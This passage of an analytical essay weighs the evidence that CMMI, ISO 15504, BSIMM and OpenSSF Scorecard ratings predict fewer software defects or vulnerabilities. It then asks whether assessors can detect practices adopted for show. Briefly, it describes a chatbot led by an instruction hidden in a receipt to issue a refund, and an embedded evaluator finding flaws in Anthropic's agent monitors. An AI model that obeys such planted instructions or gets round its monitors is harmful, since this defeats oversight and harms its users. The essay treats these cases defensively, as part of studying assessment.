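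The same researchers cite an example of the opposite pattern at Hewlett-Packard. After nine years of a quality program, the company had cut its defect density sixfold but its critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold. It had removed the easy defects first, and anyone who judged the program by total defects would have overestimated how much it helped.

The estimates for the 20-year project depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, the correlation between maturity level and severity was a weak −0.15 for defects found by users and practically zero for those found before delivery. The large differences appeared once the researchers accounted for each product's size, complexity and clarity of requirements. The adjustment was reasonable because products built at higher levels tended to be more complex, which could have hidden a benefit. But the result for defects found before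 delivery was not robust, as it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a simpler version of the model. The result for defects found by users was strong in both versions.

A bigger problem is that the study covers only one firm. The firm's maturity level mostly rose over time, so anything else that improved over the same period, such as its tools or its knowledge of the customer, would look like an effect of maturity. Harter and colleagues checked several alternatives, including team experience, turnover and team size, and none made a significant difference. The firm also used the same programming language throughout. These facts make it more plausible that maturity reduced defects, but a study of one firm can't show that a customer would do better to choose a level 5 supplier over a level 3 one.

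Higher maturity levels also helped more on large products. Among defects found before delivery, the estimated share that were severe fell from 69% at level 1 to 44% at level 5 for large products, but rose slightly for small ones, from 58% to 61%. This makes sense if a disciplined process helps mainly by keeping many people's work consistent, since a small team can do much of that by talking.

### Large and small organizations

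Size also mattered in two studies of ISO/IEC 15504, then a draft international standard for rating software processes. Like CMMI's continuous form, it scores each process separately. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) used assessors' ratings of requirements analysis (working out what the software has to do) on 56 projects in 29 organizations.

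Neither study measured defects. The sponsor of each assessment, or someone the sponsor chose, rated the project as excellent, good, fair or poor on six points: budget, schedule, customer satisfaction, meeting requirements, productivity and morale. In organizations with more than 50 IT staff, projects with better requirements analysis were rated more productive (a strong correlation, about 0.63). Their morale was also rated higher, but not by enough to rule out chance. In smaller organizations, requirements analysis showed no link with any of the six ratings.

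Of these six, how well the project met its requirements is the closest to a defect count. Projects with better processes did slightly worse on it in both groups, but the correlations were too weak to mean much. So this study supports a link between process and productivity, but not between process and quality.

The study's main weakness is that the sponsors knew about the assessment when they judged the projects, so a good score may have led them to rate a project more favorably. However, that bias would probably have raised their ratings on every measure, and only productivity showed a clear link.

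In a companion paper, *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (1999), El Emam and Birk studied design, coding and testing, with 32 to 45 projects for each. In large organizations, better design went with better ratings on five of the six measures, including meeting requirements, while better testing went only with higher productivity. The testing result is disappointing because testing is the process most like red teaming, but it was based on only 18 projects, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. In small organizations, the only link they found was between better design and keeping to schedule.

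El Emam and Birk offered two explanations for the difference. The scores may be a poor measure of small organizations, or good processes may matter less in small organizations. Either explanation would be a problem for CMMI if it also applies to CMMI, because 72% of the units CMMI Institute appraises have 50 or fewer employees, according to the institute.

The earlier research that El Emam and Birk reviewed was also mixed. One study in a single organization found fewer delivered defects where projects followed more of the Software CMM's practices, after adjusting for software size and staff ability. A second study, which covered 15 projects in one organization, found no strong evidence that higher scores went with better performance, although the relationships were all in the expected direction.

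### The 61 projects

Shah and colleagues provide the main evidence against a large effect. Of their 61 projects, 32 came from companies with a CMMI assessment and 29 from companies without one. The assessed projects averaged 12.5 defects per thousand lines of code and the others 13.5. The difference was not statistically significant, since by their test chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four if assessment made no difference. The median assessed project had slightly more defects than the median unassessed one, so the lower average came from a minority of assessed projects with unusually few.

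But nine of the 32 assessed projects were at level 1, which requires no practices, so they are weak evidence of whether maturity works. The other 23 projects average 11.9 defects per thousand lines, about 12% fewer than the unassessed projects. Shah and colleagues don't report whether that difference is significant.

The study found that level 3 projects had 1.8 fewer defects per thousand lines of code than level 1 projects, a statistically significant difference. It found no significant difference between levels 3 and 5, but with 14 projects at one level and nine at the other, it could have missed a small one. It concluded that process affects quality, but less than "one might expect".

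Shah found a similar pattern in records of 93 NASA projects. Defect density was significantly lower at medium maturity than at low maturity. It was lower still at high maturity, but the difference from medium wasn't significant. In both datasets, the clearest improvements came at the lower maturity levels.

The weakness of the 61-project study is its data, which came secondhand from the consultancy Capers Jones & Associates. The nine level 1 projects are suspiciously alike. They average 13.9 defects per thousand lines of code, with a standard deviation of only 0.25, or about 2% of the average. Real projects usually vary much more. In the NASA records, the standard deviations are between 14% and 41% of the averages.

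One possible explanation is that some of the figures were estimates. El Emam and Birk write that when clients of Software Productivity Research, another company associated with Jones, didn't count their defects, it extrapolated from similar companies that did. Shah doesn't say whether this happened with the 61 projects. If it did, the results partly reflect the consultants' opinions about which companies are alike.

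Jones has also published figures, which Shah quotes, that are much more favorable to higher levels. They fall from 0.75 delivered defects per thousand lines of code at level 1 to 0.05 at level 5, a fifteenfold difference. The two datasets probably differ so much because they cover different defects. Jones's figures include only those that remained at delivery, while the 61-project data may include some that developers found and fixed earlier. If so, both could be right, and mature organizations might make nearly as many mistakes as others but remove far more of them before release. Checking this would require the original records.

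### The CMMI Institute's 2026 results

The largest collection of results comes from CMMI Institute, which published figures in May 2026 from 24,246 appraisals. In an appraisal, an organization lists its improvement objectives, with measurements from before and after. The institute counts 88% of the 83,379 listed objectives as achieved and another 4% as soon to be achieved. Among organizations that tried to reduce their defect density, the average reduction was 22% and the median 18%.

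Appraisal teams checked these results, and the institute excluded the highest tenth of the improvements from its statistics so that extreme values wouldn't inflate the averages. But the figures can't show that a higher level predicts fewer defects, partly because the institute doesn't break them down by level. A reader can't tell whether organizations at level 5 did better than those at level 3.

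The organizations also chose their own objectives. A firm that is struggling with defects but delivering more punctually can choose on-time delivery as its objective, and its defects will then not appear in the statistics. Fewer than a fifth of the objectives concerned defect density, and the 22% describes only those. A firm can also choose an easy target, and the 92% is less impressive because we don't know how many of the targets were hard to reach.

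Percentage improvements are also a poor guide to how good a firm is now. A firm that goes from 10 defects per thousand lines of code to 8 has improved by 20%. One that goes from 1 to 0.95 has improved by only 5%, but a customer should much prefer the second firm's software.

There is also no comparison group. Similar firms that never had an appraisal may have improved just as much, for instance because everyone's tools got better. Some improvement would also happen by luck alone. Suppose a team's defect density varies randomly from year to year around an average of ten. If its managers make defect density an objective after a bad year at 12, and the next year is an ordinary one at ten, the team will report a 17% reduction, close to the institute's median, without having changed anything.

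Appraisers have to see evidence of better performance before they rate an organization at a high level, so an organization that didn't improve is less likely to reach one. Even if the institute published its results by level, a link between high levels and improvement would be partly true by definition.

El Emam and Birk described similar problems in 1999, when most of the evidence consisted of success stories from individual companies. Companies that fail to improve rarely publicize it, and companies with poor processes rarely keep the records that would reveal their failures. They also worried that people with a financial interest in assessments might suppress unfavorable studies. The institute's collection is far larger than that early evidence, but it has the same bias because the same kind of organization still decides what to report.

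The figures are even less informative about security. Only 248 of the 83,379 objectives (0.3%) concerned security, and about 27% of those, or roughly 68 objectives in six years, dealt with security incidents.

### How a narrow range of levels hides a relationship

In 2025, 99% of CMMI appraisals were at level 3 or level 5. This makes it hard to test with current data whether higher levels go with fewer defects, even if the levels work as Humphrey hoped.

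Suppose there are ten firms, two at each CMMI level, and each step up a level removes one defect per thousand lines of code. The firms also differ in ways unrelated to maturity, such as programmer talent, so one firm at each level has four more defects per thousand lines than the other.

| Level | Less talented firm | More talented firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
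| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |

Across all ten firms, the correlation between level and defects is −0.58. This is fairly strong, since −1 would mean that defects fall in a perfect straight line as the level rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Among only the four firms at levels 3 and 5, the correlation weakens to −0.45. If three quarters of the firms are at level 3 and the rest at level 5, roughly as in 2025, it weakens further to −0.40. If a customer insists on level 3 and every bidder has exactly that, the level doesn't vary, so no correlation can be calculated.

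Each level still lowers the defect rate by one per thousand lines. The correlation weakens because the firms now differ less in maturity but just as much in talent. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A weak correlation in today's data therefore wouldn't prove Humphrey wrong. But it limits how much the rating helps a buyer, who has to choose among the firms that exist. In this example, a randomly chosen level 5 firm has fewer defects per thousand lines than a randomly chosen level 3 firm three times out of four.

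Missing firms can also distort the results. El Emam and Birk point out that studies using real defect counts have to leave out firms that don't keep them, and that these firms tend to be immature. Suppose the less talented firms at levels 1 and 2 keep no records. The average is then eight defects per thousand lines at level 1, seven at level 2 and eight at level 3. A researcher might conclude that reaching level 3 has no benefit, even though any firm that moves there from level 1 ends up with two fewer defects per thousand lines. The correlation across the remaining eight firms is only −0.32.

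The statistical formula that corrects for restriction of range assumes that each one-level increase has the same effect. The 61 projects give some reason to doubt this, since there was a clear difference between levels 1 and 3 but not between levels 3 and 5. To find out, researchers would need defect counts from ordinary firms at every level, including those that would never pay for an appraisal.

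### Ordinary defects and attacks

A modest version of Humphrey's claim is probably right. Organizations that move from chaotic work to a shared, consistent process seem to produce fewer defects, or at least fewer severe ones, especially if they are large or build complicated products. The evidence that going on to level 5 reduces defects further is weaker, because it comes mainly from Motorola and one other firm. But customers comparing suppliers today usually choose between level 3 and level 5, or between two firms at the same level. Even Curtis called the model "not a quality standard" in an interview quoted in TechTarget's *CMMI*.

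Even a strong link between higher CMMI levels and fewer defects would be weak evidence about how well software resists attack. Ordinary users run into defects by accident, so a flaw that appears once in a million uses does little harm. An attacker looks for that flaw on purpose and can trigger it repeatedly after finding it.

Halving the number of defects would roughly halve the trouble they cause ordinary users, but it helps less against an attacker, who needs only one flaw. Suppose the retailer's system has 20 flaws that would let someone steal money, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each of them. The chance that he finds at least one is 88%. If the retailer removes a fifth of the flaws, roughly the average improvement that CMMI Institute reports for defects, that chance falls only to 81%. If it removes half, the chance is still 65%.

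An attacker can also succeed without exploiting anything that would be recorded as a defect. In the 20-year project, the developer's testers checked the software against its design specification, but an attacker looks for what the specification doesn't cover. When the retailer's chatbot reads a malicious instruction in a customer's receipt and issues a refund, the receipt reader, the model and the payment system may all be working as their designers intended.

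## Whether more security practices go with fewer security failures

The CMMI studies counted ordinary defects. For security, the natural source is BSIMM, whose assessors have recorded since 2008 what firms do to secure their software. If firms that do more of these things suffer fewer security failures, a similar survey of red teaming programs might produce a useful grade. BSIMM's data can't show whether they do, because the data don't include failures, but two studies of open-source software come closer to an answer.

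### How BSIMM scores a firm

Black Duck, a software security company, now runs the survey. The latest edition, the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organizations, and the model has 128 activities, according to Black Duck's *The standard for AppSec maturity*. Black Duck (2026) announced in February that the organizations have 223,700 developers in total.

*Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, describes how an assessment works. Assessors hold about 20 interviews with the head of software security, members of the security group, and people whose work the security rules affect. This takes about a month of one consultant's time. The assessors then fill in the yes-or-no scorecard and compare the firm with similar ones.

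Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022), the 13th edition, includes a scorecard for an invented firm that carries out 41 of the 125 activities then in the model. The firm doesn't use outside penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, although 114 of the 130 real firms surveyed did. Like the first edition, the report advises such a firm only to consider whether it needs the activities it lacks.

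A yes on the scorecard can cover very different work. Synopsys told firms that score themselves to give credit for an activity only when they have evidence that they do it widely and thoroughly enough. But two firms that meet that standard for mandatory code review get the same mark, even if one firm's reviewers read the code much more closely.

An activity's level depends on how common it is. The activities that assessors see most often are at level 1, less common ones are at level 2, and rare ones are at level 3. New activities start at level 3 because assessors haven't yet recorded any firm doing them. McGraw, then at the security firm Cigital, explained the levels differently in eWeek's *Secure Application Development Report Expands Security Framework*. He called level 1 "easy stuff" and said that later activities may require it. Although difficulty doesn't determine an activity's level,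 Synopsys still described level 3 activities as usually harder.

An activity can be rare because it is difficult, new, needed by few firms, or not worth doing. *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, by McGraw, Migues and West, places an external marketing program for the firm's security work at level 3, and seven of 120 firms had one. The charts in that edition score each group of activities by the firm's most advanced activity, so the marketing program alone would earn the top score for its group. A red teaming model that also assigned levels by rarity would put every new kind of test at level 3, whether or not the test found anything.

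### Common activities without a clear ladder

Weir and colleagues had access to 322 assessments of 211 companies, made between 2008 and April 2020. Two of the four authors belonged to the BSIMM team. The researchers set aside BSIMM's own levels and studied the 43 activities that development teams carry out, not those of managers and security specialists.

Twelve of these activities each appeared in at least 65% of assessments since 2015, while the next most common appeared in 47%. The 12 include using outside penetration testers, putting basic protections on computers and networks, and tracking bugs found in live software until someone fixes them.

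The researchers also wanted to know which activities firms adopt first. An assessment shows only what a firm is doing at the time, so they compared successive assessments of the 70 firms that had more than one, usually a few years apart. For each kind of activity, they calculated what share of those present at the later assessment were new since the earlier one. This share averaged 29 percentage points lower for the 12 common activities than for the rest, so they concluded that firms tend to adopt the common ones first.

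Some of that gap would appear even if firms adopted activities in no particular order. Suppose 80% of firms do activity A at any time, 20% do activity B, and firms pick up and drop both at random. Of the firms doing A at the second assessment, only 20% will be new to it, compared with 80% of those doing B. A will look like an early step and B like a late one, although no firm needed A before it could do B.

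Weir and colleagues found little sign of a sequence beyond the common 12. They looked for activities that firms adopted together and found three small clusters. One consisted of protections for cloud computing, and they couldn't explain the other two. They described the pattern as "relatively random". Firms did tend to use activities together when they belonged to the same job, such as software architect or penetration tester, so a firm's profile may depend partly on which specialists it employs.

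Firms also drop activities. Mandatory code review was among the five activities that firms most often adopted between assessments (20%) and among the five they most often dropped (13%). Basing tests on security requirements, one of the common 12, was also among the most often dropped (17%). Security awareness training has become less common, from all nine firms in the first edition to 51.2% of firms in the 15th, according to Black Duck.

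Dropping an activity isn't necessarily a step backward. Weir and colleagues think some firms no longer need security specialists to enforce certain rules because developers now take more responsibility for security. Such a firm would still score lower on a maturity ladder for dropping the activity.

Humphrey argued for levels because each one makes the next possible. The BSIMM data suggest at most two stages, a common core followed by whatever practices suit the firm. Anyone who proposes five ordered levels for red teaming would need separate evidence that the order matters.

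### No record of failures

Companies assessed with BSIMM in the last year of Weir and colleagues' data used about twice as many activities meant to prevent vulnerabilities (security flaws) as those assessed in 2015. The data can't show whether the companies' software became safer, because the dataset covers activities but not breaches or vulnerabilities.

Weir and colleagues inferred that the 12 most common activities are probably the most cost-effective. This is a reasonable guess, since large companies have money at stake and can learn from their mistakes. But companies also adopt practices because a regulator or customer requires them. One of the 12 is turning legal and other compliance rules into software requirements, which would be common even if it didn't improve security.

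The firms in the data also volunteered for the assessment and paid for it, and all of them already had a software security group. Outsiders can't check the results because individual scorecards are confidential. Weir and colleagues had to sign nondisclosure agreements to see the data.

The companies that run BSIMM sometimes claim more than these data can support. Black Duck promotes the latest edition as a guide to "what's proven to work", but the edition reports trends in what firms do, such as a rise in the number that list the components of their software. Synopsys reported in 2022 that firms with security champions, who promote security within other teams, scored about 35% higher than firms without them. But the score counts security activities, and having champions is one of those activities.

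OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, has its own Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which organizations use to assess themselves. SAMM is based on the assumption that an organization's security matures as it reaches higher levels of the model. This is a stronger claim than BSIMM's, but there was less data behind it, as Weir and colleagues found that SAMM had no database of company results to compare with theirs.

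Weir and colleagues also describe a Cisco survey that included results. In it, 4,800 IT, security and privacy professionals reported which of 25 practices their organization used and how well it met 11 security objectives. But the same people reported both, so someone proud of a security program may overrate both its practices and its success. The practices also didn't match BSIMM's closely enough for a useful comparison.

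Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, reviewed several sets of security guidelines, including BSIMM, and concluded that none had demonstrated which practices improve security. Black Duck is well placed to test this for BSIMM. By 2022, BSIMM's assessors had scored 254 firms, some several times, and large firms often have to disclose breaches. An analyst with access to the firms' names could check whether higher-scoring firms later had fewer breaches than lower-scoring firms of similar size in the same industry.

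### An automatic score for open-source projects

Zahan and colleagues used a different score, from the tool OpenSSF Scorecard. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, created the tool to rate open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Because the code and many of the vulnerabilities are public, researchers can compare scores with results for thousands of projects without asking permission.

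Scorecard runs up to 18 automatic checks and gives each a score from 0 to 10. One check looks for signs that a second person reviewed recent code changes, and another looks for a security policy file. The total is a weighted average, with a weight of 7.5 for high-risk checks, 5 for medium-risk checks and 2.5 for low-risk checks.

Suppose a project scores 10 for code review (high risk), 0 for a security policy (medium) and 10 for declaring a software license (low). The weighted scores add up to 100 and the weights to 15, so the overall score is 6.7. If a check is inconclusive, the tool leaves it out of the average.

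Scorecard is only a rough proxy for a maturity model, because it rates one project instead of a whole organization and covers only practices that are visible on GitHub. But researchers can compare its scores for security practices with actual vulnerabilities.

### Higher scores, more reported vulnerabilities

Zahan and colleagues studied packages of reusable code from npm and PyPI, the main public collections for the programming languages JavaScript and Python. They had scores for almost a million packages, but their sample included only the 2,422 for which they found usable records of vulnerabilities.

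They built four statistical models to predict the number of vulnerabilities in a package from its scores on individual practices. Three of the models explained between 9% and 12% of the variation between packages, where 100% would mean predicting every count exactly and 0% would mean doing no better than guessing the average each time. The fourth model did slightly worse than guessing the average.

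Each extra point in the total score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, rather than fewer. That is a substantial difference, since the typical package had about two. But the total score explained only 4% of the variation, so it was a poor guide to any particular package.

Popularity could explain why packages with better practices had more vulnerabilities, without the practices causing them. Popular packages attract more scrutiny and may also have more resources for security. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads a year, and the researchers didn't adjust for popularity. Also, Scorecard checked recent activity, while the vulnerabilities could date from any time in a package's life, so some projects may have improved their practices because of an earlier flaw.

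The sample also excluded every package with no known vulnerabilities. If better practices had reduced a package's count from one to zero, the package would have dropped out of the sample, and the results would not have reflected the improvement.

Despite these results, Zahan and colleagues recommended four practices, including code review and a security policy, because these had contributed heavily to their models' predictions. But a practice can help predict the number of vulnerabilities even if packages that adopt it tend to have more of them, so the models are not good evidence that adopting the four practices would make a package safer.

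### How better searching raises the count

Another explanation for the result is that projects with better practices find and report more of their flaws. Researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that someone has found, and these may be a small part of the total. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities using five techniques, while the public record at the time listed 11.

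Suppose two companies sell similar software, and one is more careful. The careful company makes fewer mistakes and has better testers, who publish every flaw they find once it is fixed. Its product is also more popular, so more outsiders examine it.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws before testing | 30 | 50 |
| Share its testers find | 80% | 20% |
| Flaws its testers find and fix | 24 | 10 |
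| Flaws left at release | 6 | 40 |
| Share of those that outsiders find within a year | 50% | 5% |
| Flaws outsiders find | 3 | 2 |
| Total reported | 27 | 12 |

The careful company's software has 6 flaws at release and the careless company's has 40, yet the careful company reports more than twice as many flaws as the careless one. Counting only the flaws that outsiders find still makes the careless company look better, because outsiders have barely looked at its product. A customer who compared either count would choose the wrong supplier.

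A count of vulnerabilities depends on both how many flaws exist and how hard people look for them. Good security practices should reduce the number of flaws, but many practices, including code review and penetration testing, work by finding flaws and so can raise the count. Red teaming also works by finding flaws, so this problem would be at least as serious for a study that judged red teaming programs by the number of reported failures.

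### A larger study with the opposite result

Three years later, Zahan and Williams tried again with far more data in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025) and found that higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities. Their study differed from the earlier one in several ways.

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from npm and PyPI | 146,951 from npm |
| Packages with no known vulnerabilities | Left out | Included |
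| Vulnerabilities counted | All those ever reported in the package | Those still open in the project or in outside code it relies on |
| Adjustment for other differences | None | Age, size, downloads, developer activity and amount of outside code |
| Higher total score went with | More vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |

Counting only open vulnerabilities may matter as much as the larger sample. A project that finds 20 flaws and fixes them all has 20 reported vulnerabilities but none open. Counting only the open ones therefore penalizes thorough searching less. Both studies could be right, because better projects may report more flaws over the years but have fewer unfixed ones at any given moment. However, a project that nobody has examined still looks secure because it has no reported vulnerabilities.

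Zahan and Williams used propensity score matching to compare similar projects. They divided the projects at the median into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. They then estimated each project's probability of being in the high-scoring half, called its propensity score, using only characteristics such as its age, size and downloads. They paired high-scoring projects with low-scoring ones that had nearly the same propensity score, and compared their results.

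For example, a large, popular project might have a 70% chance of being in the high-scoring half. If it is in that half, the researchers would compare it with a project that also had a 70% chance but ended up in the low-scoring half, not with a hobbyist's tiny project that had a 10% chance. If the high scorer has four open vulnerabilities and its match has seven, the difference is three fewer. Averaging many such differences, with some adjustment for imperfect matches, gives an estimate of how a higher score affects the number of open vulnerabilities.

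The method can balance only what the researchers measured. They had no data on the developers' skill or concern for security, either of which could raise the score and reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

Matched high-scoring projects were 1.9 lower on open vulnerabilities, but the size of the effect is unclear because Zahan and Williams don't give the unit. If it is a plain count, the reduction is about 12% of the average of 16.4 per project. But they converted the counts to logarithms when preparing the data, and on that scale 1.9 lower would mean roughly 85% fewer open vulnerabilities.

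The same uncertainty affects how long projects kept using outdated versions of outside code. High scorers were 0.5 lower on this measure, which is a reduction of about 40% if the figure is logarithmic, or half a day if it is in days, a trivial difference when the average was 634 days. The logarithmic reading seems more likely here, but the direction of both effects is more certain than their size.

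Even the direction of the relationship is partly true by definition, because one of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether the project has open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams describe the total as an average of all 18. If a project had results only for the ten checks that work on nearly every package, going from ten open vulnerabilities to none would raise its total by about 1.3 points without any change in how its developers work. That is a large increase, given that about 90% of the projects scored 3.6 or less.

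The results for individual practices avoid this problem, and most of them were also favorable. Projects that were actively maintained, or that restricted changes to the main copy of their code, had fewer open vulnerabilities than similar projects that did less of this. But so did projects that declared a software license, and it is hard to see how stating the terms for using code could prevent a security flaw. More likely, conscientious developers tend to both declare a license and keep their software secure. If the matching didn't remove this difference between developers in the license comparison, it probably didn't remove it for the other practices either.

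Code review was associated with more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden, as in the example of the careful company. That may be right, but their count includes flaws in outside code, which a project's reviewers may never read. Projects with more contributors were also more likely to review code, and the matching may not have fully accounted for the complexity of such projects.

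Both studies also fall short of testing predictive validity. The 2025 study measured practices and vulnerabilities at the same time, so it can't show that good practices came first. Because most scores were so low, it mainly compared projects that did very little with projects that did slightly more, which is of little help to a customer choosing between two well-run security programs.

In the least encouraging result, Zahan and Williams found that high-scoring projects took about 75 days longer than similar low-scoring ones to stop using outside code with a known vulnerability after a fixed version was available. The average delay was almost three years, though they had this figure for only about 22,000 packages. High scores went with faster repairs among larger, newer and more popular projects, but with slower repairs among small, old ones. They suggest that extra procedures may slow down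 a project with few people to carry them out. A small red team could have the same trouble if it had to adopt a long list of practices to earn a grade.

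## Whether assessors can tell working practice from paperwork

Lists of security practices may predict failures poorly because two organizations can report the same practice when only one of them follows it. Sociologists use the term "symbolic adoption" for taking up a practice to gain approval without making it part of daily work. An assessor who can't recognize symbolic adoption will give both organizations the same grade.

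### Why organizations adopt practices for show

The theory goes back to 1977 work by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Organizations need the approval of regulators, customers and peers, and one way to get it is to adopt the practices these groups expect. But a new practice costs money and can disrupt work that is going well enough. An organization can get the approval and avoid the disruption by adopting the practice officially while its staff carry on as before.

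This needn't involve lying. Suppose the retailer's bank asks whether the retailer red-teams its chatbot. The retailer buys a testing tool and gives it to a compliance officer, who runs it every month and files the results. The engineers who build the chatbot never read them, so the chatbot is no safer, even though everything the retailer tells the bank is true.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, by Angst, Block and colleagues, compares symbolic adoption to putting an alarm company's sticker on a house with no alarm. The sticker may deter burglars for a while, but the researchers expected attackers to learn over time which defenses were real. They cite earlier studies that found symbolic adoption of recycling programs, codes of ethics and CEO incentive plans.

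One cited study found that US hospitals were more likely to adopt quality programs in earnest if an accreditation body actively inspected them and enforced its rules. Outside examination may therefore also change what red teaming programs do, but a voluntary maturity rating may have less effect because it has no enforcement behind it.

### Breaches at 5,000 hospitals

In 2017, Angst and colleagues tested whether symbolic adoption could explain why spending on computer security doesn't always prevent data breaches. Hospitals suited the question because US law requires them to protect patients' data but lets them choose many of the technologies and decide how far to build them into daily work. The researchers combined three sources of data on over 5,000 US hospitals, which had 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013.

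The researchers had no direct measure of whether a hospital's adoption was symbolic, so they inferred it with a growth mixture model. This statistical method assumes that a population contains hidden groups whose outcomes change differently over time, and identifies the groups that best fit the data. The outcome here was the likelihood of a breach, and they settled on two groups. The model also used hospitals' characteristics to predict which group each belonged to.

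Angst and colleagues found that security investments reduced breaches over time among hospitals they called substantive adopters. Among those they called symbolic adopters, the investments were less effective and breaches became more likely. The researchers had predicted that more security technology would reduce breaches across hospitals as a whole, but it didn't. They concluded that the difference between the two groups had hidden the benefit.

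If they are right, an assessor learns very little by counting security products, because the same product helps one hospital and not another. That would also be true of red teaming tools.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers used the breach record both to identify the two groups and to show that security worked differently in them. Suppose 100 hospitals buy the same useless product. By luck, breaches then become rarer at 50 of them and more common at the other 50. An analyst who sorts the hospitals by this trend and calls the first 50 substantive adopters will wrongly conclude that the product works only for substantive adopters.

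The actual analysis also used hospitals' characteristics to help sort them into groups. Before looking at the results, the researchers had used the theory to predict seven characteristics of symbolic adopters, and six of the predictions were right. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, slower to try new technology and part of smaller hospital systems. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, because they put education and research first, but these hospitals were more often substantive adopters.

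If each prediction had an even chance of being right, at least six of the seven would be right only about 6% of the time. However, the characteristics overlap, since small hospitals may tend to belong to small systems, so six successes are weaker evidence than they would be if the predictions were independent.

The characteristics probably mattered a great deal, because at least four in five of the hospitals had no breach in nine years, and a record with no breaches reveals little about a trend. For most hospitals, "symbolic adopter" may therefore mean little more than "small, old and run for profit". Such a hospital could adopt security products in earnest and still get less out of them, for example because it has fewer specialists or old computers that are hard to protect. Angst and colleagues themselves note that older hospitals are likely to have more outdated systems.

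The study is a good reason to distrust lists of adopted practices, but it doesn't give an assessor a way to recognize symbolic adoption. If she used the hospitals' characteristics as a guide, she would mark down small companies for being small, so she needs to find out what people do at work.

### Ratings that organizations give themselves

Letting organizations rate themselves is the cheapest way to get a rating. They know their own work best, but they also have the most reason to count paperwork as practice. Researchers can measure how much organizations exaggerate by comparing their self-ratings with those of independent examiners.

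Goldenson and colleagues report one such comparison from a 1990s survey of 138 people at 56 software organizations in the United States and Canada. The survey took place between one and three years after each organization's assessment under the Software CMM. Respondents stated their organization's current maturity level, and Goldenson and colleagues found "relatively little difference" between these levels and the appraised levels.

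This is weak evidence that self-ratings are reliable. The respondents' organizations had already been through an appraisal, so many of them only had to remember the result. They also had little to gain from exaggerating to a researcher. A supplier filling in a customer's questionnaire without ever having had an appraisal has no result to remember and more to gain from exaggerating.

In the survey, the vast majority of organizations drew up action plans after their assessments, and over 70% changed their processes in at least some projects. But more than four in ten respondents reported only limited success, or almost none, in dealing with the problems the assessment had found. An assessor who gave credit for action plans would have given it to nearly every organization, including those that had fixed very little.

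Other survey answers count against the view that assessment mainly produces paperwork. Over 80% of respondents said their processes had not become more bureaucratic. In the commercial and government sectors, more mature organizations had fewer paperwork requirements than less mature ones. The researchers worried that managers of improvement programs would praise their own work, so they also sought answers from a project manager and a respected senior developer at each organization. They found no consistent differences between the three groups' answers. This might not hold if the organizations needed a particular maturity level to win a contract.

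A recent example from AI shows that a self-assessment and an independent check can partly agree. The AI company Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, including the risk from using AI to automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked that part of the August 2026 report using a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

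If the result were a maturity level, even a small disagreement like this could change the grade of a program near a threshold.

### Whether two assessors would agree

Independent assessors may also disagree with each other. A simple way to measure this is to have two assessors rate the same organizations separately and count how often they give the same level, but this count can make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

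Nearly all CMMI appraisals now end at level 3 or level 5, so two assessors who assigned levels at random in the 2025 proportions would still agree about 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement the assessors close, with 0 meaning none of it and 1 meaning all of it. If two CMMI assessors agreed 80% of the time, their kappa would be only about 0.47.

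The survey Goldenson and colleagues describe offers only indirect evidence on this point. Managers as a group were no more positive than developers, but a manager and a developer at the same company could still have disagreed. If managers were more positive at half the companies and developers at the other half, the differences would cancel out.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that assessors can disagree widely even when they have good data. To measure how much Anthropic's model improvement had sped up, METR compared growth in scores on a combined index of benchmarks with the earlier rate. It estimated that scores were growing 1.9 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so two careful assessors could have used the same scores to report either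 almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

Whether a red team has chosen the right attackers to imitate is a much vaguer question than how fast scores are rising, so assessors will probably disagree about it at least as much, unless a rubric specifies what evidence to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about assessors at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

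### Assessors who work inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly through an external connection, shortly before release. Such tests reveal little about how a company works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. One example from Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses its models. A grade for a red teaming program would have to cover such questions.

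In 2026, AI companies began to admit embedded assessors, independent evaluators who have access to internal systems, staff and documents and usually work in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone who only read Anthropic's monitoring policy would probably have missed them.

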